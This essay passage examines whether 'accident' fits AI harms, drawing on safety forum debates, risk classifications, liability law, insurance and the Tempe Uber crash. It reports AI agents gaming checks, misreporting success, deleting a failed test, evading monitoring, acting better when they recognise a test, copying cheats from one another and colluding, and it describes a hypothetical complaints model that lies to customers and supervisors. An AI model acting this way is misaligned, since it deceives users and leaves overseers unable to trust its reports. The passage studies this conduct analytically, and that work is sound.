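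John Wentworth said that the word "accident" usually suggests a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industrial accidents, rather than a harm that nobody could have predicted. Byrnes gave an example of a foreseeable accident, in which a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and drives through the front door of an IKEA. Krueger replied that people who say "accident" often proceed as if the result were unforeseen or unforeseeable. When Byrnes asked for examples, Krueger couldn't point to a specific conversation but said that it came up regularly.

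Arnold and Toner (2021) warned policymakers in *AI Accidents* that even the most advanced AI tools can "unpredictably fail", but added that policymakers can help reduce the risk. Most of Girasek's respondents likewise believed that accidents in general are both unpredictable and preventable.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) supports Krueger much more strongly. It says that accidents happen despite developers "having good intentions and following reasonable safety practices". By that description, a failure caused by a developer who cut corners would not be an accident. Yet the paper also criticizes AI developers in the same passage because they often "move fast and break things" instead of adopting the safety norms of high-stakes industries, and it says that standard safety engineering should significantly reduce accidents. It is hard to see how moving too fast could cause accidents if they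 happen only to developers who already follow reasonable practices.

Byrnes objected to the idea that the word "accident" excuses people, since people get blamed for accidents all the time. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, answered that a child who breaks a vase and says "it was an accident" is asking not to be blamed. Byrnes thought the child was asking for less blame than for breaking it on purpose. A parent who answers "you should have been more careful" accepts that it was an accident and blames the child anyway. Byrnes also pointed out that the Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which President Carter set up after the nuclear plant's partial meltdown, assigned plenty of blame in its report.

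Coutu and Byrnes agree that the word "accident" separates a careless act from a deliberate one, but they disagree about whether it also makes carelessness seem more forgivable than it is. The Three Mile Island report shows that investigators can find fault with an event that everyone calls an accident. But looking for fault is an investigator's job, and Evans was worried about people who don't have that job.

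People can draw some of the inference Krueger complains about without relying on the word "accident". In a conversation with Amodei published by the Future of Life Institute (2016), a speaker asked whether anyone would really hold a company or its programmers liable for harm they didn't want, from systems "almost by design bound to behave in unpredictable ways". The speaker's doubts came from the lack of intent and the unpredictability, so someone who shared them would probably keep them after switching to the word "failure".

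Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that "accident" invites blame when the harm comes from a product. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents, and they blame Boeing. Shah thought that "structural", by contrast, suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there is a rhetorical case against talking about structure, but worried that without such talk people would expect developers to solve the problem by taking more care, and would overlook the incentives to take less. This is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint than to Krueger's original one. The two complaints are compatible, but the remedy for developers escaping blame too easily is to hold them individually to account, while the remedy for bad incentives is rules that bind all developers.

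### Looking for another word

AI safety writers had as much trouble replacing "accident" as the BMJ did. One commenter suggested "disaster", much as insurers say "collision" instead of "accident". Rob Bensinger replied that a deliberate mass killing with AI would also be a disaster.

Evan Murphy then suggested "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Bensinger thought that a machine learning researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" might not feel reckless at work and so conclude that the warning is about someone else. The term would also draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the AI's properties. Like the BMJ's "medical errors", "recklessness" assumes an explanation before anyone has investigated.

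Bensinger's own complaint was that "accident" sounds minor. People use the word for breaking a plate, so it seems too weak for the destruction of a universe. Murphy answered that "catastrophic accident risk" would fix this. Girasek's survey didn't ask about seriousness, and the campaigners against "accident" had little reason to raise it, since readers already know that a fatal car crash is serious.

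Krueger preferred to drop the distinction and have people say specifically what they mean, though "unintentional" would probably be better than "accident" in most cases. The CDC had chosen "unintentional" for its injury tables.

Byrnes wanted to keep a short way to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. In Byrnes's experience, newcomers keep assuming the worry is about deliberate killing even after 25 explanations that it isn't. Krueger granted that *Concrete Problems* was probably right to simplify in this way, but added that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Byrnes's test is whether anyone wanted the outcome, so if a company knowingly takes a 5% chance of catastrophe and the catastrophe happens, it counts as an accident. Krueger would not call it one, because the company knew the risk.

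Krueger and Byrnes came closer to agreeing on whether accident and misuse cover the whole danger. Krueger later explained that the main objection was to using the two words as a dichotomy. Byrnes then described a war in which each side's generals tell their AGI to win even if bystanders die, and the two AGIs together kill everyone. Each system did what its designers intended, and Byrnes wouldn't necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. Byrnes agreed that "accident vs misuse" is a bad dichotomy for existential risk from AGI, but regarded cases of unclear intention as exceptions that people can usually set aside.

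### A model that deceives its users

All these writers assume it is clear whose intentions count. Suppose a company trains a model to handle customer complaints and measures its success by how many it closes. The company wants satisfied customers, but the model comes to aim at closing complaints, whatever happens to the customers. It tells them refunds are on the way when they aren't, and writes false notes for the supervisors who check its work.

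Nobody at the company wanted this, so it is an accident under the 2016 definition. Amodei and colleagues described a simpler case, a cleaning robot that hides from people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* would class the company's case as "misalignment", a term it reserves for AI systems that "knowingly act against developer intent". It uses "accident" for harm that neither the humans nor the AI realised would result.

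One commenter on *Proposal* thought that "accident" was the wrong word for a powerful AI with aims of its own, and that the situation would be more like a war. People might let such a system into the world by accident, but "the agency of our enemy" is what makes it frightening afterwards. *Proposal* argues that this is still an accident with heavy machinery from the creators' point of view, and that thinking of it that way discourages people from projecting human desires onto software.

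Both descriptions are useful, for different purposes. An investigator deciding how far the company is responsible needs to know what its staff intended, and whether they could have foreseen that counting closed complaints would reward lying. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat also needs to know what the model is aiming at. A railing prevents falls partly because people who fall aren't trying to get past it. A model that pursues an aim may find another way to reach it when somebody blocks the first, and it may behave well in tests and badly where nobody is checking. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such a model than for a lamp. The company needs methods from fraud detection and security as well as ordinary accident prevention.

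So "accident" can mislead people about this model even if they know that the harm was foreseeable, avoidable and somebody's fault. The word can suggest that nothing was working towards the harm. Public health writers didn't need to discuss this implication, because kerosene and car tyres don't have aims. An engineer can test whether a model is working towards a result, without deciding whether it has real intentions, by blocking its route to that result and checking whether it finds another.

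### Dropping the line between misuse and misalignment

If an AI system pursues a harmful goal, it may not matter much who gave it that goal. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argues for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become more able to act on their own, people will misuse them by telling them to go off and do something, and the systems will then behave much like misaligned ones.

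Ngo adds that the technical defences overlap. Monitoring an AI system for bad behaviour takes much of the same infrastructure as monitoring its users. Detecting a model that will switch to a hidden plan in certain circumstances is similar to detecting a backdoor, a trigger planted to change a model's behaviour. Stopping one AI system from sending another a message that makes it misbehave is similar to stopping a person from jailbreaking a system, which means getting round its safeguards with a cleverly written prompt.

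For governments, Ngo thinks the kind of actor matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. The risk that terrorists will build bioweapons is a reason not to let everyone download powerful models. But military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and states will have powerful AI whatever happens, so open release might help the defenders. Similarly, a misaligned system on a server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely. Ngo would group these dangers under "misaligned coalitions", meaning groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately.

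The argument works best for detecting and containing a system that is already misbehaving. Ngo allows that misuse and misalignment differ in "the very first bit", but prevention often has to start there. If a manager told the complaints model to lie, the company should deal with the manager, but if training produced the lies, it should change the training so that it no longer rewards closed complaints. Ngo's category also covers only attempts to grab power, so most everyday AI failures, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, would still need a name.

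### The words in current use

Three prominent current classifications of AI risk do not use "accident" as a main heading. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks in its 2025 and 2026 editions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) divides them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from many earlier classifications, records whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

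| Classification | Term for harm the makers did not want | Where the deceptive complaints model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accident | Accident |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Accident | Accident, possibly with structural causes |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 | Misalignment or accident | Misalignment |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misalignment or mistake | Misalignment |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Malfunction | Malfunction |
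| MIT AI Risk Repository | Unintentional, if the AI did not pursue the outcome either | Caused by an AI, intentional |

DeepMind's scheme divides what Amodei and colleagues called accidents into misalignment, where the AI system knows that its makers wouldn't want the result, and mistakes, where it doesn't. The division is practical because a developer has to treat a misaligned system as an adversary, whereas better testing can catch many mistakes. DeepMind also describes structural risks as harms for which no single agent is at fault. Two years earlier, Shah had said that the word "accident" sounded as if it meant this kind of harm.

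"Malfunction" fits the complaints model less well, since a model that lies effectively to close complaints is in one sense working very well. The MIT scheme handles the case better because it records who caused the harm separately from whether the harm was intended, much as the CDC's grid separates intent from mechanism. But a reader who sees only the label "intentional" could think the company meant to cheat its customers.

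More general writing still uses the word "accident". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Wikipedia's definition of the field, which begins with "preventing accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences". In *AGI Safety*, a talk that divides AI risk into misuse and "rogue AI", the speaker uses "accident" only for a nuclear disaster set off by a false alarm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* still applies the word to AI, but with a much narrower meaning than it had in 2016. If a cleaning robot knowingly hid from its owners, that would have counted as an accident in 2016 but would now count as misalignment.

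## Whether AI failures can be foreseen and prevented

The public health case against "accident" applies to AI only if most AI failures, like most injuries, are both foreseeable and preventable. The two properties are separate. For example, physicists can predict very accurately how much of a lump of uranium will decay in a year, but they can't prevent any of it.

Epidemiologists can predict road deaths in total but not individually, because each person's daily risk is tiny while the total is fairly steady. Pless quoted 3,500 deaths a day. In a world of about 6.9 billion people, that gave the average person roughly a one in two million chance of dying on the road on any given day. If the deaths were independent, the daily total would typically vary by about 59 either way (the square root of 3,500), which is less than 2%. Real counts vary more, since one crash can kill several people and traffic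 changes at weekends and holidays, but forecasters can allow for those changes in traffic.

A steady rate also lets people test precautions. If a city lowers its speed limits and builds crossings, and road deaths then fall further than in similar cities, some road deaths there were probably preventable, even though nobody can identify the people who were saved.

### How often AI agents cheat

Researchers have begun to collect statistics of this kind on reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats by passing the check on its work without doing the work properly. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in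 a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. If a company gives Fable 5.2 a hundred tasks, each with an independent 4.1% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case of cheating is 1 − 0.959^100, or about 98%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%, over a hundred tasks and more than 99.9% over a thousand. The company can't tell which run will go wrong, but it would have a poor case for claiming that nobody could have foreseen the cheating.

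The tracker also gives some evidence that developers can prevent cheating. Given the same scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%, and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Differences this large suggest that cheating is not inherent to AI agents.

The calculation depends on rates that are rough. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, which puts the chance of at least one case in a hundred runs between 70% and almost 100%.

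Independence is a bigger assumption. Suppose a model always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 24. Its average rate is 4%, very close to Fable 5.2's. But if a company uses it for only one kind of task, which is equally likely to resemble any of the scenarios, the company has a 4% chance of seeing cheating in every run and a 96% chance of seeing none. Real models show some sign of behaving a little like this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick, tentative study on a different set of tests, found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall and that two of the test environments accounted for most of the cheating.

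AI agents that work together can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing AI agents alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

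Tests also do not reproduce ordinary use. In one environment designed to tempt models, peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was part of a benchmark, and its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. If a model can recognise a test without being told, its score may understate how often it would cheat in ordinary use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some instances.

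Field data are scarcer but support the same conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an AI agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. These behaviours only partly overlap with Gray Swan's definition, so the agreement with its better scores may be a coincidence. But at a rate of 2%, a company with thousands of sessions would see enough cases to plan for them.

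### Invented court cases

Invented legal citations are better documented publicly than most AI failures because judges write down what went wrong. A language model produces text that resembles the text it learned from, and legal citations follow a regular form, with two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model can therefore easily produce a convincing citation to a case that never existed.

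The failure became famous through *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury suit against an airline in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and then stood by them. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. They also had to write to every judge they had falsely named as author of one of the six nonexistent opinions.

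Castel limited the penalty to what would deter these lawyers and others from doing it again. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he later rightly called naive (Willison, 2025). By then, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had started a database of court decisions on the problem. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

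Most of the people responsible were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. By 2026, none of those lawyers could plausibly have called the risk unknown. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a look back at the three years since *Mata*, states, "we know the risks, and these are them".

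The number of court decisions about fake AI citations may now be falling. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools, but the counts can't show whether he is right. He explains that the database covers only court decisions, not the larger number of fake citations that no judge has written about. Some of the decline could come from judges who no longer find a fake citation worth discussing. Fake citations are more numerous in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

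Looking up each cited case is a simple way to keep invented citations from reaching a judge. Hicks describes a free tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. A lookup won't show whether a real case supports the lawyer's point, which requires careful reading, or whether a higher court has since overturned it, which requires a service that tracks later rulings. Giving the model real legal documents to search is only a partial fix. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialist research tools that work this way still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time.

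Training people isn't enough either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained staff. He filed quotations that did not exist. When someone pointed this out, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court took a more direct approach and changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A rule like this could still fail if people sign without checking, but a court could also look up the citations in every filing itself, which wouldn't depend on lawyers remembering their training.

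### Does "hallucination" make it sound natural?

Lawyers and journalists usually call these invented cases hallucinations. In medicine, a hallucination happens to a person and is nobody's fault. In a court filing, the model generated a fake case, and then a person filed it without checking. "Hallucination" describes the invention but not the failure to check, which is the part a lawyer can reliably prevent.

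Critics of the word "hallucination", like the advocates of "confabulation", usually object that it makes a model sound like a person. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Sherwood, 2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, relays one book's version of this objection, which adds that a language model's entire purpose is to make things up. That claim makes invented cases sound even more natural than "hallucination" does, since a hallucination is a departure from how a model normally works. On the book's view, better models would not cure the problem, and prevention would depend on people checking the output.

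There is little sign that the word "hallucination" has stopped anyone from looking for remedies. Charlotin used it in the name of his database and still describes hallucinations as "mostly a technical issue" that people can partly fix. Judges have fined lawyers over "hallucinated" cases just as they fined Mata's lawyers over "fake" ones. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* used "mishap", one of the words that the BMJ's editors had rejected, for the case of a California lawyer who lost the right to act in a Massachusetts case and faced up to $10,000 in costs.

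Still, a more exact term is just as easy to use. Westlaw, one of the two main legal databases, warns readers that a decision discusses "unverified citations", which indicates that somebody did not check them.

### Normal accidents

A lawyer can look up a citation before filing it, but some failures are harder to catch in time. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He used "normal" to mean that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they happen often.

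Such systems have two properties, and Perrow's theory requires both. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A university has only the first property, since a problem in one department can last for weeks without affecting the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but people can easily tell what is happening when it bursts.

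Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed more. Each fault was small and familiar, but the combination was new to the operators, and they had minutes to understand it.

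Perrow argues that adding safety devices only partly solves the problem, because every device is another part that can interact with the rest. Better management can't fully solve it either. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation can't easily have both.

Perrow still blamed accidents on the people who designed such systems, profited from them and decided to run them. He thought it unfair to blame operators, as investigators tend to do, when the system had presented them with something they could not understand. Where the possible damage was catastrophic and alternatives existed, as he believed was true of nuclear power, he thought society should abandon the technology. So an accident can be the fault of whoever chose to build the plant, even if its details were unforeseeable and nobody on duty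 could have avoided it.

Other researchers disputed how much the theory explains. A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which looked complex and tightly coupled but had remarkably few disasters. They credited constant training, backup systems, and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a worrying number of near misses, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected that Perrow never gave a way to measure complexity or coupling, and that the theory covers very few accidents. Most famous disasters, including several that Perrow excluded, came from managers who ignored warnings.

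Hopkins's objection matters most to whether "accident" is the right word. If most disasters follow ignored warnings, the public health writers are right about most disasters, and a company that blames complexity should have to show that it had no warning. The theory is also hard to refute, since a long safe period may only mean that the accident hasn't happened yet.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied Perrow's theory to AI. They argued that AI systems are already highly complex, that coupling will tighten as they interact directly with each other, and that a normal accident is only a matter of time. But this depends on how people use the systems. A legal brief, for example, can wait while somebody checks it. Even the surprises in that setting have tended to be recoverable. When Castel attached one of the invented *Mata*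 opinions to his ruling as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis both copied it into their collections, with working links to other fake cases. Nobody had planned for this, but both companies removed the text within days.

A team of AI agents that share their work and act within seconds is much closer to Perrow's description. Vaid found a failure that Perrow would have recognised, in which a safeguard did not contain the fault. Most agents copied a cheat from the shared record even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Keeping a rejected cheat in the record showed other agents how to do it. The results suggest hiding rejected work from the other agents, which loosens the coupling and does not require engineers to understand every interaction first.

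### Failures with no record

All the rates so far come from failures that have happened many times. A new kind of failure has no past cases to count, and people tend to overestimate how much that absence proves. If something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. If an AI system has run for 1,000 days without a catastrophe, the risk could still, by that standard, be 0.3% a day, which would mean a two in three chance of catastrophe within a year. Developers also replace their models every few months, so part of that record describes a system no longer in use.

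Developers therefore judge the chance of a catastrophe instead of measuring it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company changed the rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before, argues partly from experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also lists a weakness in that argument: a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

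However, people can foresee a kind of failure without a record of it by thinking about how a system works. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking ten years before Gray Swan's tracker, using the example of a cleaning robot that might switch off its own vision. Krueger's claim that the danger from AI is obvious also rests on such reasoning, since there is no record of past extinctions to draw on.

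Reasoning of this sort is much less reliable than counting. Writers have foreseen many AI failures that haven't happened, and someone who correctly predicts a kind of failure may still not know when it will come or how bad it will be. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI communicated and worked together before a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. Well before then, a researcher could have imagined AI agents colluding, but had no rate to work out how many tests a company could run before it happened.

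### Preventable at what cost

Governments could prevent nearly all road deaths by limiting every car to walking pace. They don't, because people want to get to work in a reasonable time. When public health writers call injuries preventable, they usually mean preventable with trade-offs that people would accept, but readers can't tell that from the word alone.

Invented citations take little effort to prevent. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and one who doesn't have time to do so shouldn't file the brief. People without lawyers are in a harder position. A ban on AI would stop their invented citations, but many of them use AI because they can't get a lawyer, and some would have no other help. An automatic check by the court would burden them much less.

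Catching each failure by an AI agent can take more work as failures become rarer. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to review a run and always spots cheating. At Fable 5.2's rate of cheating, the reviewer would read about 24 runs for each case found, which takes six hours. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, it would take 125 runs and 31 hours. If the harm from a missed case is small and easy to undo, such as a deleted file with a backup, a company might sensibly review every run of the first model and only a sample from the second. It would be wrong to call the cheating it missed unavoidable, because the company chose to let some through rather than pay to review every run.

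The same reasoning is harder to apply to a catastrophe. A company that weighs the cost of delaying a model against the harm the model might do has to estimate the probability of that harm, and for a first catastrophe the estimate is a matter of judgement. Two careful people can differ by a factor of a hundred without either making an arithmetic mistake. They may then disagree about whether a year's delay is worthwhile, even if they agree that it would prevent the catastrophe.

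## Who answers for harm that nobody intended

When a company decides against a precaution and somebody gets hurt, people ask who is responsible. "Responsible" can mean at least four things: having caused the harm, deserving blame for it, owing compensation, or having the job of preventing it. People arguing about whether the word "accident" excuses anyone can switch between these meanings without noticing.

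Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot to answer its staff's questions, and the chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose for a patient. The nurse, near the end of a double shift, administers it and harms the patient. The chatbot's answer and the nurse's action both caused the injury, but most of the blame might belong to a manager who had cancelled the pharmacist's checks to save money. The hospital probably owes the compensation, since employers generally have to pay for harm their staff carelessly cause at work. The chatbot's developer might be mainly responsible for preventing a repeat, because only the developer can correct the error for every hospital at once.

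Calling an injury an accident denies that anyone meant the harm, which rules out the worst kind of blame, but it doesn't change what caused the injury. The label's effect on compensation depends on the law. In some legal settings, an injured person gets paid only if the event was an accident.

### Negligence and recklessness

The law has long treated some unintended harm as blameworthy. People are negligent if they fail to take the care a reasonable person would take in their position, even if they never thought of the danger. They are reckless if they know about a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. The definitions vary between countries, and a prosecutor usually has to prove a worse lapse than a person suing for damages does.

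If the developer never tested the chatbot's answers about doses, it was probably negligent. If it tested them, found that one in fifty was dangerously wrong, and released the chatbot to hospitals without a warning, it was probably reckless. Both cases would count as accidents under Amodei and colleagues' definition, because nobody wanted to hurt a patient.

Judges need a way to decide how much care is reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under this formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent work on files worth $50,000, with a 2% chance each year that it will destroy them. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000 a year. If a backup would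 cost $200 a year, the firm is negligent to go without one.

The formula is much less useful for a first catastrophe, because people who disagree about how likely the catastrophe was may also disagree about whether a developer was negligent.

### When "accident" gets somebody paid

Corfield explains that before Britain's Workmen's Compensation Acts, an injured worker could claim from an employer only by proving negligence. Under the Acts, the worker needed to show an injury by accident. So in court, the worker argued that the event was an accident and the employer argued that it wasn't.

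Judges interpreted the word "accident" generously. When the strain of working a machine brought on a rupture to which a man named Fenton was already prone, they ruled it an accident. They also counted a wool sorter's anthrax as an accident, though Lord Robertson objected that anyone who caught a fatal infection at work would now need only a doctor to testify that "a micro-organism did it, and the accident is there".

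The most useful case for judging what the word "accident" implies is that of a stokehold worker on the steamship *Majestic* who died of heat stroke, although the ventilation was good and other men had worked there for years without serious harm. The Lord Chancellor described heat stroke as a danger that often threatens such workers and that precautions generally avert, but he still held that the death was an accident. The law evidently did not require an accident to be unforeseeable or unavoidable. An accident did not have to be blameless either, since the early definition that Corfield quotes covers mishaps whether or not somebody else's negligence caused them.

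It was still hard to say what counted as an accident. The Court of Appeal refused to call it an accident when a man fell ill after breathing sewer gas for six hours. Corfield could not see why six hours in a sewer was too indefinite an event to count when a longer spell in a stokehold did.

The Acts could still have helped employers avoid blame. If a worker can get compensation without proving fault, no court has to decide whether the employer was careless. But an employer that pays for every accident has a financial reason to prevent accidents, at least if its insurer charges more to firms with bad records.

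The word "accident" has a similar role in liability insurance today. Many companies that are sued turn first to their commercial general liability insurance. *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, a guide to insurance cover for AI by the law firm Saxe Doernberger & Vita, explains that these policies typically pay for bodily injury or property damage caused by an "occurrence", generally defined as an accident. A company whose AI system hurts someone may therefore want to call the event an accident so that its insurer will pay.

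Courts disagree about whether an accident requires an unintended act or only an unintended result. In February 2026 a Delaware judge, applying California law, ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against claims that its platforms had harmed children, because the complaints described only deliberate conduct, such as designing the platforms to maximise engagement. A month later a California jury found Meta negligent, and Meta argued that the verdict showed its conduct could have been accidental. The judge rejected this argument in May, in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC’s Motion for Reargument* (2026). Under California law a company can be liable for negligence even if there was no accident of the kind its policy covers. The duty to defend also depends on the complaints and on what the insurers knew when Meta asked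 for cover, so a later verdict could not restore that duty.

Meta appealed in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks the judge read the term too narrowly and points out that most courts count a deliberate act as an "occurrence" if its result was unexpected and unintended.

The narrow reading could matter a great deal for AI, because developers deliberately choose what data to train on, what to reward and when to release a model. If deliberate choices rule out an accident, a patient could win a negligence case against a small chatbot company and then find that the company has no insurance to pay the award. A court might treat that company differently from Meta, because Meta allegedly designed for the engagement that did the harm, while nobody designs a chatbot to get doses wrong. In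 *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, the law firm Wiley expects disputes over cover in cases of alleged psychological harm from chatbots.

Insurers have started to avoid the question by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage arising out of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI covers any trained system able "to create content or responses" (Big I, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Some insurers have gone further with what the law firm Lathrop GPM calls absolute exclusions, which remove cover whenever the use or development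 of AI is involved.

Such an exclusion applies whether or not a chatbot's wrong answer was an accident. The ISO wording might not apply to a driverless car that fails to recognise a pedestrian, since recognising things is not obviously creating content, but an absolute exclusion would. Companies may eventually be able to buy the missing cover separately. Another law firm, Fenwick, compares the exclusions to those in the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers removed hacking from general policies and then sold separate policies for it.

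Insurance may be inadequate for the largest harms. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A law that made developers pay for every accident would have a similar limit, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The threat of owing ten times its assets therefore deters it little more than the threat of bankruptcy.

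### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

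With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an emergency and then, as designed, delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

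Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed the disabled brake on engineers' fear of looking worse than competitors. The reasons in the NTSB report are more technical. Volvo and Uber both explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Both explanations might be true, since engineers can have a technical reason for a decision and also be under pressure to make it. But the technical problem was solvable. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar's frequency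 and kept Volvo's braking on.

Krueger has objected to calling the disabled brake simply an accident, and the objection holds on either explanation, because somebody switched off the brake deliberately even though nobody meant to kill Herzberg. The dispute over Meta's insurance also depends on the distinction between a deliberate act and its unintended result. To decide whether the engineers were negligent or reckless, a court would need to know how much danger they saw and what they expected to prevent a crash instead of the brake.

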